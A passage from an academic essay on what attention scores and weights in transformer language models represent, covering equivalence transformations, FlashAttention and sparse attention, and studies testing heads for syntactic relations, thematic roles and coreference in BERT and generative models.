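For example, let M multiply the first two components of a query by 10 and the last two by 0.1. The query of "punched" changes from (2, 0, 2, 0) to (20, 0, 0.2, 0), and the key of "tiger" from (1, 0, 1, 0) to (0.1, 0, 10, 0). Their dot product is 20 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 10 = 4, as before. The two models behave identically on every text, but someone inspecting the new query might conclude that the attention of "punched" depends mainly on whatever the first component stands for. This is awkward for Giunti and Garavaglia's reading of each query component as a property,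 since M changes those properties without changing the model's behavior, but it doesn't affect their single attention property A.

Position encoding can limit the choice of M. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove that the sine and cosine encoding of the original transformer does not restrict this choice, while rotary encoding removes most of the freedom. Rotary encoding inserts a rotation between the query and the key, based on the distance between the tokens, and M cancels out only if it commutes with all such rotations. For a head with 64 query components, this reduces the free numbers in M from 4,096 to 64. The M in the example still cancels out because it treats both components of each rotated pair alike, but a matrix that swapped the first and third components would not.

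Most current models use rotary encoding, which makes their query and key components less arbitrary than BERT's, but still not unique. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that multiplying a head's query parameters by any positive number and dividing its key parameters by the same number leaves the scores unchanged, but makes the gradients of one set of parameters larger and those of the other smaller. A ranking of heads by gradient size may therefore reflect an arbitrary choice of scale.

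None of these changes affects the relation between the two token vectors, because the product W_QᵀW_K stays the same. The relation can also stay the same when the product changes. Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so one could rotate every token vector, adjust the parameters to match and get the same scores. Mallory, who places content in relations between embeddings, also distinguishes content stored in a network's parameters from the content of its activations. In those terms, a head's parameters would hold a general way of comparing tokens, and a score would be the result of one comparison.

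The relation holds between token vectors, however, and in later layers each token vector mixes information from many words. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested how well BERT's vectors can be traced back to their original tokens. They trained a mapping from each layer's vectors back to the input vectors and checked whether the nearest input vector in the same text belonged to the right token. It usually did, though less reliably in later layers. A separate gradient-based analysis found that the original token typically remained the largest single contributor to its vector. Describing the relation as one between the words "punched" and "tiger" is therefore a fair approximation in early layers but less safe in later ones.

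### The vector that a token contributes

A token with a large weight contributes little if its value vector is short. The length of the raw value vector is not a reliable measure, though, because one can multiply W_V by a constant and divide W_O by the same constant without changing the output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, avoid the problem by measuring the vector after W_O has converted it. In the notation used here, they replace the weight a_ij with the length

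‖a_ij W_O v_j‖

They ran the 12-layer, 144-head version of BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages averaging 122 tokens. Within a head, the standard deviation of the vector length ‖W_O v_j‖ was on average 22 per cent of its mean. The correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for BERT's separator token, whose large weights therefore overstate its contribution, but only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Rarer words also had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, whereas their weights were almost unrelated to frequency (0.06). BERT thus gives common words less influence mainly through their shorter vectors, which a study of weights alone would miss.

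Kobayashi and colleagues also checked whether lengths match word alignments made by people better than weights do. They trained a German-to-English translation model with five random seeds and matched each target word to the source word with the largest weight or the largest length. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent with weights and 25.0 per cent with lengths. An established alignment program, fast_align, had an error rate of 28.4 per cent.

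These figures depend on which row of the table is used, and that choice affected the error rates more than the choice between weights and lengths. The best results came from the step at which the model takes the target word as input. When Kobayashi and colleagues instead used the step at which the model produces that word, the error rates rose to 47.7 and 41.4 per cent.

Later work by Goel and colleagues on discarding stored tokens supports the general point, since taking values into account improved methods that had relied on weights. But length does not fully describe a token's contribution. It ignores direction, so two long vectors may cancel each other, or point in a direction that no later layer uses. It also doesn't show that a token with a value of zero, like "punched" in the worked example, still reduces the weight on the others.

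Some recent models, including Qwen3-Next, use gates that multiply each component of a head's result by a number between 0 and 1 (*Gated Sparse Attention*, 2026). The average gate value is about 0.12, so the gates suppress most of what they act on. In these models, the contribution of "tiger" to "punched" depends on the gate as well as the weight and the value.

### Different weights with the same output

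Brunner and colleagues proved that a head can often produce the same output from different weights. Suppose a head's values have two components and it attends to four tokens. "Tiger", "punched" and "panther" keep their earlier values of (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), and "lion" has the value (0.5, 0.5). Weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, in that order, give the output (0.55, 0.35). Weights of 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 give the same output, because the value of "lion" is the average of the values of "tiger" and "panther". The difference between the two patterns therefore cannot affect any later layer.

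In BERT, where value vectors have 64 components, such alternatives exist for any text of more than 65 tokens, except in extreme cases where one token takes nearly all the weight. Brunner and colleagues proposed splitting each row of weights into a part that cancels out and a part that affects the output, which they call effective attention. In BERT, raw and effective attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as texts grew longer, up to the limit of 128 tokens. Sentences written to test grammar are usually much shorter than 64 tokens, so this result is not a serious problem for studies that use them.

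For long texts, the idle part is large. A row of 1,000 weights that must sum to 1 can vary in 999 independent directions, and at most 64 of those affect the output of a 64-component head. Changing a single score usually does affect the output, though, because the effect derived earlier, a_ij(v_j − o_i), is seldom exactly zero. An experiment that changes one score can therefore have a clear effect even when more than one pattern of weights would produce the original output.

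Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, found a gap in the proof by Brunner and colleagues, which showed that alternative weights would give the same output but not that the head's queries and keys could produce them. The table of scores for a text is the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so its rank cannot exceed d_k, which rules out some alternatives. Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that weights are unique more often than the proof implied, though not always. They also built variants with shorter keys or longer values, which make alternative weights harder to find, and reported no loss of accuracy on ten text classification datasets.

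Naim and Asher (2024) give a stronger defence of attention weights in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*. They remove the idle part of each row while keeping the row's sum at 1, and call the result efficient attention. In their experiments, different weights that led to the same prediction had the same efficient attention, within rounding error. Swapping one efficient pattern for another changed the predictions. This supports treating efficient attention as a cause of the output.

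Efficient attention can be negative, although Naim and Asher also claim that it never is and that it is therefore a set of proportions. For example, if three tokens have the one-component values 1, 0 and −1 and the weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their procedure turns the weights into about 0.818, 0.333 and −0.152, which sum to 1 and give the same output, 0.97. A negative number is hard to read as a token's share of attention. The procedure also raises the middle token's share from 1 per cent to 33 per cent, although the head did nothing differently. Efficient attention identifies what matters for the output, but it does not describe how the head ranked the tokens.

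### Whether a running model contains the number

A text of 128,000 tokens would need about 16 billion weights for each head, and moving so many numbers in and out of a processor's main memory is slow. *FlashAttention* (2022) introduced an algorithm that never writes the full table of weights to main memory. It loads keys and values into fast on-chip memory and processes them one small block at a time. For each receiving token, it keeps a partial output and, as *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) explains, two running statistics: the highest score so far and the sum of the exponentials.

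In the worked example, the first block contains "tiger" and "punched", with scores 2 and 0. The algorithm subtracts the highest score, 2, from each and takes exponentials, which gives 1 and 0.135. Their sum is 1.135, and the partial output is (1, 0). The second block contains "panther", with a score of 1, which adds exp(1 − 2) = 0.368 to the sum and (0, 0.368) to the partial output. Dividing (1, 0.368) by the final sum, 1.503, gives (0.665, 0.245), the same output as before. If a later block contained a higher score, the algorithm would rescale the sum and the partial output to match. Subtracting the maximum keeps the exponentials small and doesn't change the output, because subtracting the same constant from every score leaves the softmax unchanged.

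This calculation never divides an individual exponential by the sum, so it never produces the weights. The chip computes each score but keeps it only briefly. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that FlashAttention is exact and that its memory use grows linearly with the text's length, though its computation still grows with the square of the length.

If a vehicle had to be a stored number, switching to FlashAttention would remove the representation without changing the model's output. It makes more sense to treat the weight as a quantity that describes the calculation, much as average speed describes a journey even if no instrument records it. This answer works only because FlashAttention computes the same function as ordinary attention, so it doesn't extend to sparse attention, which computes a different one.

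*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, describes a small additional network called an indexer, which chooses the tokens that the main heads may attend to. It computes an index score for each pair:

I_ij = Σ_h w_ih ReLU(q′_ih · k′_j)

The sum runs over the indexer's own heads, w_ih is a number computed from the receiving token, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The queries and keys are marked with a prime because the indexer has its own parameters for them (*AttentionIndex*, 2026). The main heads compute scores only for the 2,048 tokens with the highest index scores. In a text of 100,000 tokens, the last token has main scores for about 2 per cent of the text. In a text of fewer than 2,048 tokens, the selection excludes nothing, so it does not affect experiments on single sentences.

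The index score is a new candidate for the vehicle, and it differs from an ordinary score in two ways. Only the order of the index scores affects the selection, and DeepSeek trains the indexer to match the summed attention of all the main heads. A head that tracks subjects contributes only one term to that sum, so its pattern may be hard to find in the index scores. But if the indexer left the subject out of the selection, no main head in that layer could attend to it.

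DeepSeek reports no substantial loss of performance compared with the previous version, which scored every pair. This suggests that most scores in a long text make little difference, but the evidence is indirect, because DeepSeek trained the model on nearly 944 billion tokens with the selection in place, and the model could have adapted to it.

According to *LiteTopK* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 builds on the same mechanism. Engineers are also trying to reduce the work that index scores require. *LiteTopK* combines scoring and selection so that the processor doesn't have to write index scores to main memory, and *AttentionIndex* looks for most of the same tokens with less work. *IndexCache* (2026) reuses selections across layers, so the tokens that a head can attend to may depend on a comparison made in a different layer.

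Linear attention does away with pairwise scores altogether. In its simplest form it drops the softmax, which lets one regroup the calculation:

Σ_j (q_i · k_j) v_j = (Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ) q_i

The model only needs to keep the matrix in brackets and add one term to it per token. In the worked example, the matrix has the rows (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying it by the query of "punched" gives (4, 2), which is 4 times the value of "tiger" plus 2 times the value of "panther". The factors 4 and 2 are the same dot products as before, although the model never computed a dot product for either pair. The DeltaNet layers in recent hybrid models also revise the matrix as they add to it, so a token's contribution can depend on later tokens.

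Linear attention is therefore a reason to treat the relation between query and key, rather than the score, as the vehicle in general. The output still depends on how the query of "punched" relates to the key of "tiger", even though the layer never computes a number for that pair. Linear attention also weakens Mallory's contrast between attention and recurrent networks, because a linear attention layer is a recurrent network whose hidden state makes such relations usable.

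### Matching the vehicle to the claim

Neuroscientists face a harder version of this choice. Mace, in *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, considers engrams, the changes in the brain that are supposed to store memories. Researchers have variously identified engrams with molecules, synapses and groups of neurons, and it is hard to choose among these because an intervention in a brain usually alters several of them at once. Mace calls this difficulty vehicle disjunctivism. She also describes vehicle indefinity, which is uncertainty about a vehicle's boundaries. If a researcher adds a few neurons to a group, it is unclear whether the new group is a better approximation of the same vehicle or a different vehicle.

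Experimenters can separate rival candidates more cleanly in a transformer than in a brain, because they can overwrite a weight and leave the values alone, or do the reverse. But the score determines the weight, and the weight scales the value, so a change to the score has its effect by changing the weight and the weighted value. An experiment that changes the score therefore can't show that the score is the vehicle and the weight is not.

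It is still hard to say where the vehicle begins and ends, because a subject may span several tokens and several heads may attend to it. Kobayashi and colleagues sometimes added up the vectors from all the heads in a layer before measuring the length of the sum, which in effect treats the whole layer as the unit. Averages over heads are easy to compute and to compare between models, but they don't show which of the heads does the representing, which is Mace's objection to similar averages in neuroscience.

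Mace takes these problems as a reason to be pragmatic about what counts as a vehicle. For attention, one pragmatic way to choose the number is to start from the claim someone wants to make.

| Claim | Suitable vehicle | What can vary without effect |
|---|---|---|
| The head ranks "tiger" above "panther" as the subject of "punched" | Difference between two scores | A constant added to the whole row |
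| "Tiger" has two thirds of the weight that the head distributes for "punched" | Attention weight | Shifts of weight between tokens whose values give the same mixture |
| "Punched" receives mainly information about "tiger" from this head | Weighted value after W_O | Directions that no later layer reads |
| The model relates verbs to their subjects, however the software does the calculation | Relation between token vectors | The choice of basis for queries, keys and the residual stream |

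Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. An attention weight of 0.665 on "tiger" shows that "punched" receives mainly information about "tiger" only if the converted value vector for "tiger" is long enough and differs enough from what the other tokens supply.

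## Testing for subject, object and who did what to whom

To test whether a head's scores track a grammatical relation, researchers can use large collections of sentences in which linguists have annotated the relations between words. They can run these sentences through a model and count how often the head's highest weight falls on the word annotated as having that relation. A high hit rate would answer the first of the four questions about a score, but it wouldn't show whether later layers use the score.

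### The head-by-head test

The annotations usually take the form of dependency parses, in which every word except the root of the sentence has one parent, the word it belongs to grammatically. In "The tiger punched the panther", "punched" is the root and the parent of both nouns. "Tiger" is its subject and "panther" is its direct object. (Linguists call the parent the "head" of the relation, which has nothing to do with attention heads.)

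Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran BERT on Wall Street Journal sentences annotated with grammatical relations. For each word, they recorded which other word had the largest attention weight in each of the 144 heads. They then counted, for each relation, how often that was the annotated word. They tested both directions, from a word to its parent and from the parent to the word. For the roughly 8 per cent of words made up of several tokens, they summed the weights going to the tokens and averaged the weights coming from them.

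The softmax preserves order, so the word with the largest weight in a row also has the largest score, unless a word spans several tokens. The test therefore suits claims that a head ranks one word above another, but it ignores the size of the weight. Clark and colleagues left the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text out of the test, so a word with 2 per cent of the weight can count as a hit if most of the rest goes to those tokens.

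The test also covers only words that have the relation in question. A high hit rate for direct objects means that objects attend to their verbs in that head, but subjects might too, and then the head would not distinguish the two roles. One of BERT's heads had the best hit rate for four relations: adjectives, auxiliary verbs, passive auxiliaries and nouns that modify other nouns. All of these usually come just before their parent, so the head may be tracking something broader than any of the four.

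### Baselines and the choice of the best head

A head's hit rate means little on its own, because related words are often a typical distance apart. "The" often stands directly before its noun, so a head that always attended to the next word would find the right noun about half the time. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at whichever fixed distance works best for the relation. To find a subject's verb, the best rule picks the next word and is right 45.5 per cent of the time. To find a direct object's verb, it picks the word two back, as in "punched the panther", and is right 40.0 per cent of the time.

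A hit rate is more impressive the further it exceeds the baseline. BERT's best head for verb particles, such as "up" in "gave up", had a hit rate of 99.1 per cent, but the baseline, a fixed-distance rule, reached 91.4 per cent. The best head for direct objects had a lower hit rate, 86.8 per cent, but exceeded its baseline by 46.8 points.

A head could beat this baseline by following a more flexible rule about position. Suppose that in some head every noun attends to the nearest verb on its left. Then "panther" would attend to "punched" in both "punched the panther" and "punched the very old panther", while the fixed-distance rule fails on the second phrase. The head would get a high hit rate for direct objects, but "night" would also attend to "slept" in "The tiger slept all night", where "night" is not an object.

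Picking the best of many heads also inflates the result. Suppose all 144 heads have a true hit rate of 40 per cent and we test each on 100 words. The standard error is about 4.9 points. If the heads are independent, the best one will on average score about 2.6 standard errors too high, at nearly 53 per cent. With 10,000 words, luck adds only about 1.3 points. Choosing the head on one set of sentences and measuring it on another removes this bias.

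Another check is to repeat the procedure on an untrained network, as Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) did in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* with a 384-head version of BERT. With random parameters, the best head for each relation had a hit rate between 11 and 22 per cent, far below the trained model's. The highest rate was for clausal subjects, as in "That he left surprised us", possibly because such subjects are rare. Every percentage they report for this relation is consistent with a sample of 27 examples. Further training on a task about meaning raised BERT's hit rate for it from 48.1 to 63.0 per cent, which would be a difference of four examples.

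### Results for single relations

The table shows five relations, with all figures given as percentages. The BERT-base figures are from Clark and colleagues. The BERT-large figures are from Htut and colleagues, who used different texts and ignored the direction of the relation.

| Relation | BERT-base, best head | Fixed distance | BERT-large, best head | Fixed distance | Untrained, best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
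| Subject | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Determiner | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Adjective | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Adverb | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 11.8 |

The two studies agree closely on direct objects and determiners, and neither luck nor a fixed distance can explain those results. The evidence for subjects is weaker, since the best head misses about two in five. For nearly all relations, Clark and colleagues got their best results from attention that runs from a word to its parent. So the score that best tracks the subject relation in BERT is in the row for "tiger", with "punched" as the attended word.

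In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues ran a similar test on the encoders of translation models, which read the English source sentence and have 48 heads each. They called a head syntactic if its hit rate was at least 10 per cent above the fixed-distance baseline. In an English-to-Russian model trained on WMT, a standard translation dataset, the best head at attending from verbs to their subjects had a hit rate of 45 per cent, against a baseline of 35. In a model trained on film subtitles, the best head had a hit rate of 77 per cent, against a baseline of 45.

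Voita and colleagues suspect that grammatical person explains the difference. About 91 per cent of subjects in the WMT data are in the third person, compared with 47 per cent in the subtitles. A Russian verb often changes its form with the person of its subject, so finding the subject helps a model more when it translates subtitles. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the head tracks subjects because the translation depends on them.

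Voita and colleagues also removed heads to find out which ones the translations depended on. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and trained the model further with a penalty on open gates, which closed most of them completely. With 38 of the 48 encoder heads gone, the WMT model's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, fell by only 0.15 points from about 30. The subtitle model lost 0.25 points with only four heads left. With 17 left, it still had heads for every function they had identified, including the syntactic ones.

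This suggests that the syntactic heads are useful, but it is not direct evidence about their scores. Removing a head also removes the values it passes on. Heads that simply attend to a neighbouring word survived too. Training continued during the removal, so heads could change function, and some positional heads began to track syntactic relations as other heads were removed.

### Whole sentences

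No single head comes close to a complete parse. Across all relations, BERT's best head picked the right parent for 34.5 per cent of words, compared with 26.3 per cent for a rule that always picks the next word. Htut and colleagues used a more generous test, searching each table of weights for the tree with the highest total weight and supplying the correct root. The resulting trees were only slightly better than those from a rule that makes each word depend on its neighbour.

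Several heads together do much better. Clark and colleagues trained a probe that adds up the weights from all heads to predict each word's parent, and it was right for 61 per cent of words. A small network given only word vectors and the distance between the words reached 58 per cent. When the two words also determined how much each head counted, the probe reached 77 per cent, but only 30 per cent with attention from an untrained BERT. The weights contain a good deal of grammatical information that word identity and distance don't supply. But the probe learned to combine them from annotated parses, and BERT may never do anything similar.

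All of this is compatible with the claim that one head's scores represent one relation, because a head can track direct objects without also tracking adverbs.

### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

Tracking could be a side effect of training that contributes nothing to the model's grammar. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) by training BERT models from scratch. They first followed the hit rate through ordinary training, where it rose abruptly somewhere between 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards the models improved on BLiMP, a grammar test that uses pairs of sentences, only one of which is acceptable.

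They then changed the training objective to

L = L_MLM + λ Σ_i Σ_{j∈D(i)} γ(i, j)

L_MLM is BERT's usual loss, which measures its error in guessing hidden words. D(i) is the set of words whose parent is word i, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between i and j. A positive λ penalises attention between grammatically linked words, and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs. GLUE is a set of language understanding tasks.

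| Attention between linked words | Loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for developing grammatical abilities, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Guessing scores 0.5 on BLiMP, and the penalised model kept about 70 per cent of the ordinary model's advantage over that. They grant that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it needs. Increasing syntactic attention also didn't improve grammar, and it made the model worse at predicting words.

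Grammatically linked words are often neighbours, so the penalty also hinders heads that attend to neighbours for other reasons. Across ordinary training runs that differed only in their random starting parameters, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how syntactic a model's attention was and how well the model performed. Their results make it likely that attention between linked words helps a model learn grammar, but don't show that a trained model still relies on it.

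### Generative models

Most of this work concerns BERT and translation encoders. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of heads in generative models, leaves out the BERT studies and calls many of their conclusions outdated. By contrast, *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) treats syntactic heads in large language models as amply demonstrated. However, four of the five studies it cites for this are from 2018 and 2019 and examined models like BERT or translation models.

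With the causal mask, each pair of words can be tested in only one direction. For subjects, this is usually from the verb back to the subject, the less successful direction in BERT.

In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) applied the best-head test to Pythia, a family of generative models with published checkpoints from throughout training, and to small GPT-2 models they trained themselves. They counted a hit when the highest weight lay between a word and its parent. The hit rate again rose suddenly early in training, and BLiMP scores rose afterward, so the sequence Chen and colleagues saw in BERT also occurs in models that generate text.

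In 2021, Ryu and Lewis identified four heads in GPT-2 small that, at a verb, usually give their highest weight to the subject. They used Voita and colleagues' criterion, with the word just before the verb as the baseline. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026), Timkey and Linzen forced these four heads to attend to a different noun. They describe the evidence that the heads matter as mixed to negative.

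*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) covers newer models and reports that a single head in Llama 3 8B, and another in Aya Expanse, strongly influences which grammatical construction a translation uses. The experiment replaced a head's output with its output on a different input. It therefore shows that the heads affect syntax, but not that their attention scores track any relation between words.

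### Grammatical and thematic roles

In "The tiger punched the panther", a high attention score between "punched" and "tiger" could reflect the grammatical role of "tiger" or its thematic role. Grammatically, "tiger" is the subject of the verb. Thematically, the tiger is the agent because it does the punching, and the panther is the patient because it is punched. The passive separates the two kinds of role. In "The tiger was punched by the panther", "tiger" is still the subject, but the tiger is now the patient.

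The tests on annotated text do little to distinguish a word's grammatical role from its part in the event. The annotation scheme that Clark and colleagues used has a separate label for subjects of passive verbs, so their figure for subjects comes from active clauses, where the subject is very often also the agent. In natural text, a model can also infer roles from plausibility, for example that a boy kicked a ball and not the reverse.

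In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) avoided such clues by using sentences in which either party could have performed the action. They studied BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion), which were all trained mainly to predict words and had no further training for other tasks.

Denning and colleagues started their first experiment with 94 active sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". Each had a passive version with the same roles, "The author was saved by the lawyer", and an active version with the roles reversed, "The author saved the lawyer". Two further versions used near-synonyms as controls, such as "The attorney rescued the writer". To compare two sentences, they took one token's vector from each and calculated the cosine of the angle between the vectors. They used the opening token in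 BERT and the full stop in the other models, and reported results for the last layer.

In all four models, the original sentence was closer to the one with reversed roles than to its own passive in most of the sentence sets. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the proportion of such sets was 77 to 91 per cent in Llama 2 and 95 to 100 per cent in BERT. In contrast, 120 students who rated pairs of sentences for similarity from 1 to 100 rated the original as more similar to its passive, which has the same meaning, than to the sentence with reversed roles.

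Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences the models' representations more than roles do. Shared words may explain part of the result, because the reversed sentence contains the same words as the original, whereas the passive adds "was" and "by". In all four models, the reversed sentence was also closer to the original than "The attorney rescued the writer", which has the same construction and nearly the same meaning but different words.

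### Classifying roles from attention weights

An overall similarity might miss role information held in a few components of the vector, so the second experiment searched for it. Denning and colleagues wrote 50 sets of sentences about giving. Each set had 12 constructions in two versions, for instance with the man or the woman as the giver, for a total of 1,200 sentences. The constructions include "The man gave the woman the milk", "It was the milk that the man gave to the woman" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". The giver is the agent, and Denning and colleagues call the receiver the patient.

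They trained linear classifiers to decide whether two sentences from a set had the same roles or reversed roles. Half the pairs were of each kind, so guessing would be right half the time. They trained each classifier on 9,000 pairs from 10 of the constructions and tested it on 200 pairs from the other two, once for each of the 66 ways to leave out two constructions. A classifier therefore could not succeed by memorising constructions, although the test nouns had also appeared in training.

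They first gave the classifier the hidden units, the components of the sentence vector. Accuracy was often significantly above chance but mostly below 60 per cent. The best result came from layer 5 of GPT-2, with a confidence interval of 59 to 67 per cent. Accuracy also ranged from 32 to 99.5 per cent depending on which constructions they left out.

They then gave the classifier the attention weights of one head at a time. They did this only for BERT, because some of the weights go from earlier words to later ones, which a causal mask forbids. The four relevant words in each sentence form 12 ordered pairs: the giver, the receiver, the verb and the thing given. They left out the two pairs between the verb and the thing given, which involve neither the giver nor the receiver. That left 10 weights for each sentence, or 20 for two sentences being compared.

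The best head, head 5 in layer 11, reached 79 per cent accuracy, and this barely depended on how much the two constructions differed. Its accuracy was 80.1 per cent when they differed in none of three syntactic features (active or passive, the form of the objects, and whether the sentence begins with "It was") and 78.4 per cent when they differed in all three. Several other heads were also highly accurate, and Denning and colleagues conclude that role information was reliably available in a large number of BERT's 144 heads. Some of those heads may have been only modestly accurate, since accuracies only slightly above 50 per cent could also be statistically significant.

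The paper compares the best head with people, 70.3 per cent of whom rated same-role pairs as more similar than reversed ones. The two figures measure different things, because the participants rated similarity without knowing that roles were being tested, while the classifier was trained on thousands of labelled examples.

A simpler analysis of the same head is more informative about its scores, because it needs no classifier. The verb and the thing given both attended more to the agent than to the patient. Patients attended more to agents than agents did to patients. These differences held across most of the constructions, active and passive, so the head doesn't just track the grammatical subject.

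But a shallow rule would produce the same pattern. The rule picks the noun after "by" if the sentence contains "by", and otherwise picks the nearest noun before the verb. It finds the agent in all 12 constructions, but it would fail on "The man near the girl gave the woman the milk", where it would pick "girl", and on "The man gave the woman the milk by the river", where it would pick "river". Sentences like these would distinguish a head that tracks agents from one that tracks these surface cues. They would also make it possible for the head to pick the wrong agent, as the fourth question requires.

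### Roles in weights but hardly in hidden units

Denning and colleagues take their results to mean that language models can extract thematic roles but that roles only weakly influence their sentence representations. A head computes its attention weights from the tokens' hidden units, so it may seem odd that the weights could contain information that the hidden units don't. If the weights among "man", "woman" and "gave" show who the giver is, the vectors entering that layer must together contain this information.

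This is because the two tests used different parts of the model. The hidden-unit test used only the opening token's vector, and nothing in BERT's training requires that vector to record who gave what to whom. BERT uses it to predict whether two passages belong together, and predicts a hidden word from the vector at that word's position. The role of "man" could be stored at "man" or at "gave". In their similarity analysis, Denning and colleagues also tried the average over all tokens and BERT's verb token, and got much the same result. But a vector can contain role information without that information dominating its similarity to other vectors.

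The classifier's task was also easier with the weights. It received 10 numbers per sentence, each for a known pair of words. From the hidden units it received between 768 and 4,096 numbers that did not correspond to known word pairs, and it had to find one linear rule that worked for all 50 sets of nouns. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden units might contain the roles in a form that a linear classifier cannot find.

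So the contrast better fits Mallory's view that the role is implicit in the relation between two token vectors, and that the head turns this relation into a number. It doesn't show that BERT represents roles in its attention weights instead of its vectors. Denning and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether later layers use the number to determine who did what.

They also suggest testing generative models, which would allow a narrower version of the experiment. In both "The tiger punched the panther" and "The tiger was punched by the panther", the verb can attend to "tiger" but not to "panther". If a head's scores track the subject, "tiger" should get about the same score at the verb in both sentences. If they track the agent, "tiger" should score lower in the passive. One would have to compare the score for "tiger" with that of another word in the same row, such as "the",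 because only differences between scores affect the output.

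## Testing for coreference

Two expressions corefer when they pick out the same thing. In "Mary opened the door. She was late", "Mary" and "she" corefer, and linguists call "Mary" the antecedent of "she". A verb and its subject are in the same clause and usually close together, but coreferring expressions can be in different sentences, with no typical distance between them. An expression can also have several antecedents, because a text may refer to Mary many times. Unlike attention scores, coreference has no direction, because if "she" corefers with "Mary", then "Mary" corefers with "she".

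### A coreference head in BERT

Clark and colleagues also ran their best-head test on CoNLL-2012, a set of texts in which annotators marked the expressions that corefer. They cut the texts to 128 tokens. For each mention with an antecedent, they took its main word, such as "lawyer" in "the lawyer from Leeds". They counted a hit if the largest attention weight from this word was on the main word of any of the mention's antecedents.

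A fixed distance would be a poor baseline here, so three other rules serve as baselines. The first picks the nearest other mention, and the second picks the nearest mention with the same main word. The third looks for a mention with exactly the same words, then for one with the same main word, then for one that agrees in number, gender and person, and finally accepts any mention. The table gives the percentage of hits.

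| Method | All mentions | Pronouns | Proper names | Other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest mention | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Elaborate rule | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| BERT's best head | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |

The head, which is in layer 5, beats the nearest-mention rule by 38 points, so it doesn't just track distance. The comparison slightly understates its performance, because the rules choose only among mentions while the head can attend to any word. But the test leaves out mentions that have no antecedent, so it can't show whether the head distinguishes a new person from one already mentioned.

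*Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, a 2021 review, describes another early test of BERT, on reflexive pronouns such as "herself". The test compared the attention from the pronoun to each candidate antecedent. Attention tended to be higher for the correct antecedent, although it did not always follow the effects found in natural language.

### Reference or matching features

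The elaborate rule uses only the words themselves and their number, gender and person, yet it does slightly better than BERT's head. So a head could reach 65 per cent without any sensitivity to who or what the words refer to. Clark and colleagues suggest that the head may match synonyms loosely, which would help explain why it beats the same-word rule by 18 points on ordinary nouns. But that would still be matching words, and "the doctor" and "the physician" may be two different people.

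Texts in which reference and surface features come apart would test this better:

| Text | Reference | Prediction if the head matches features |
|---|---|---|
| "One tiger slept. Another tiger ate." | Two different tigers | The second "tiger" attends to the first |
| "Anna won the race. The winner was tired." | "The winner" is Anna | "Winner" has no reason to attend to "Anna" |
| "Mary frightened Anna because she was loud." / "Mary feared Anna because she was loud." | "She" is probably Mary with "frightened" and Anna with "feared" | "She" favours the same name in both |

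The last pair also works for generative models, because the verb comes before the pronoun. Many of the usual test sentences don't work for these models, because the word that determines the referent comes after the pronoun. In "Mary lent Anna money because she was rich", "she" is Mary, but if we replace "rich" with "poor", "she" is Anna. With a causal mask, the scores at "she" must be identical in both sentences, since the text up to that point is the same. Any difference could appear only in the scores of later tokens.

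### Pronouns in generative models

In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) found a head in Qwen3-1.7B that resembles BERT's. In "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", "her" attends to "Mary" and "he" attends to "John", though gender alone would identify both antecedents. When they added "them" to the end of the sentence, "them" attended to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister", most strongly to "and" and "sister".

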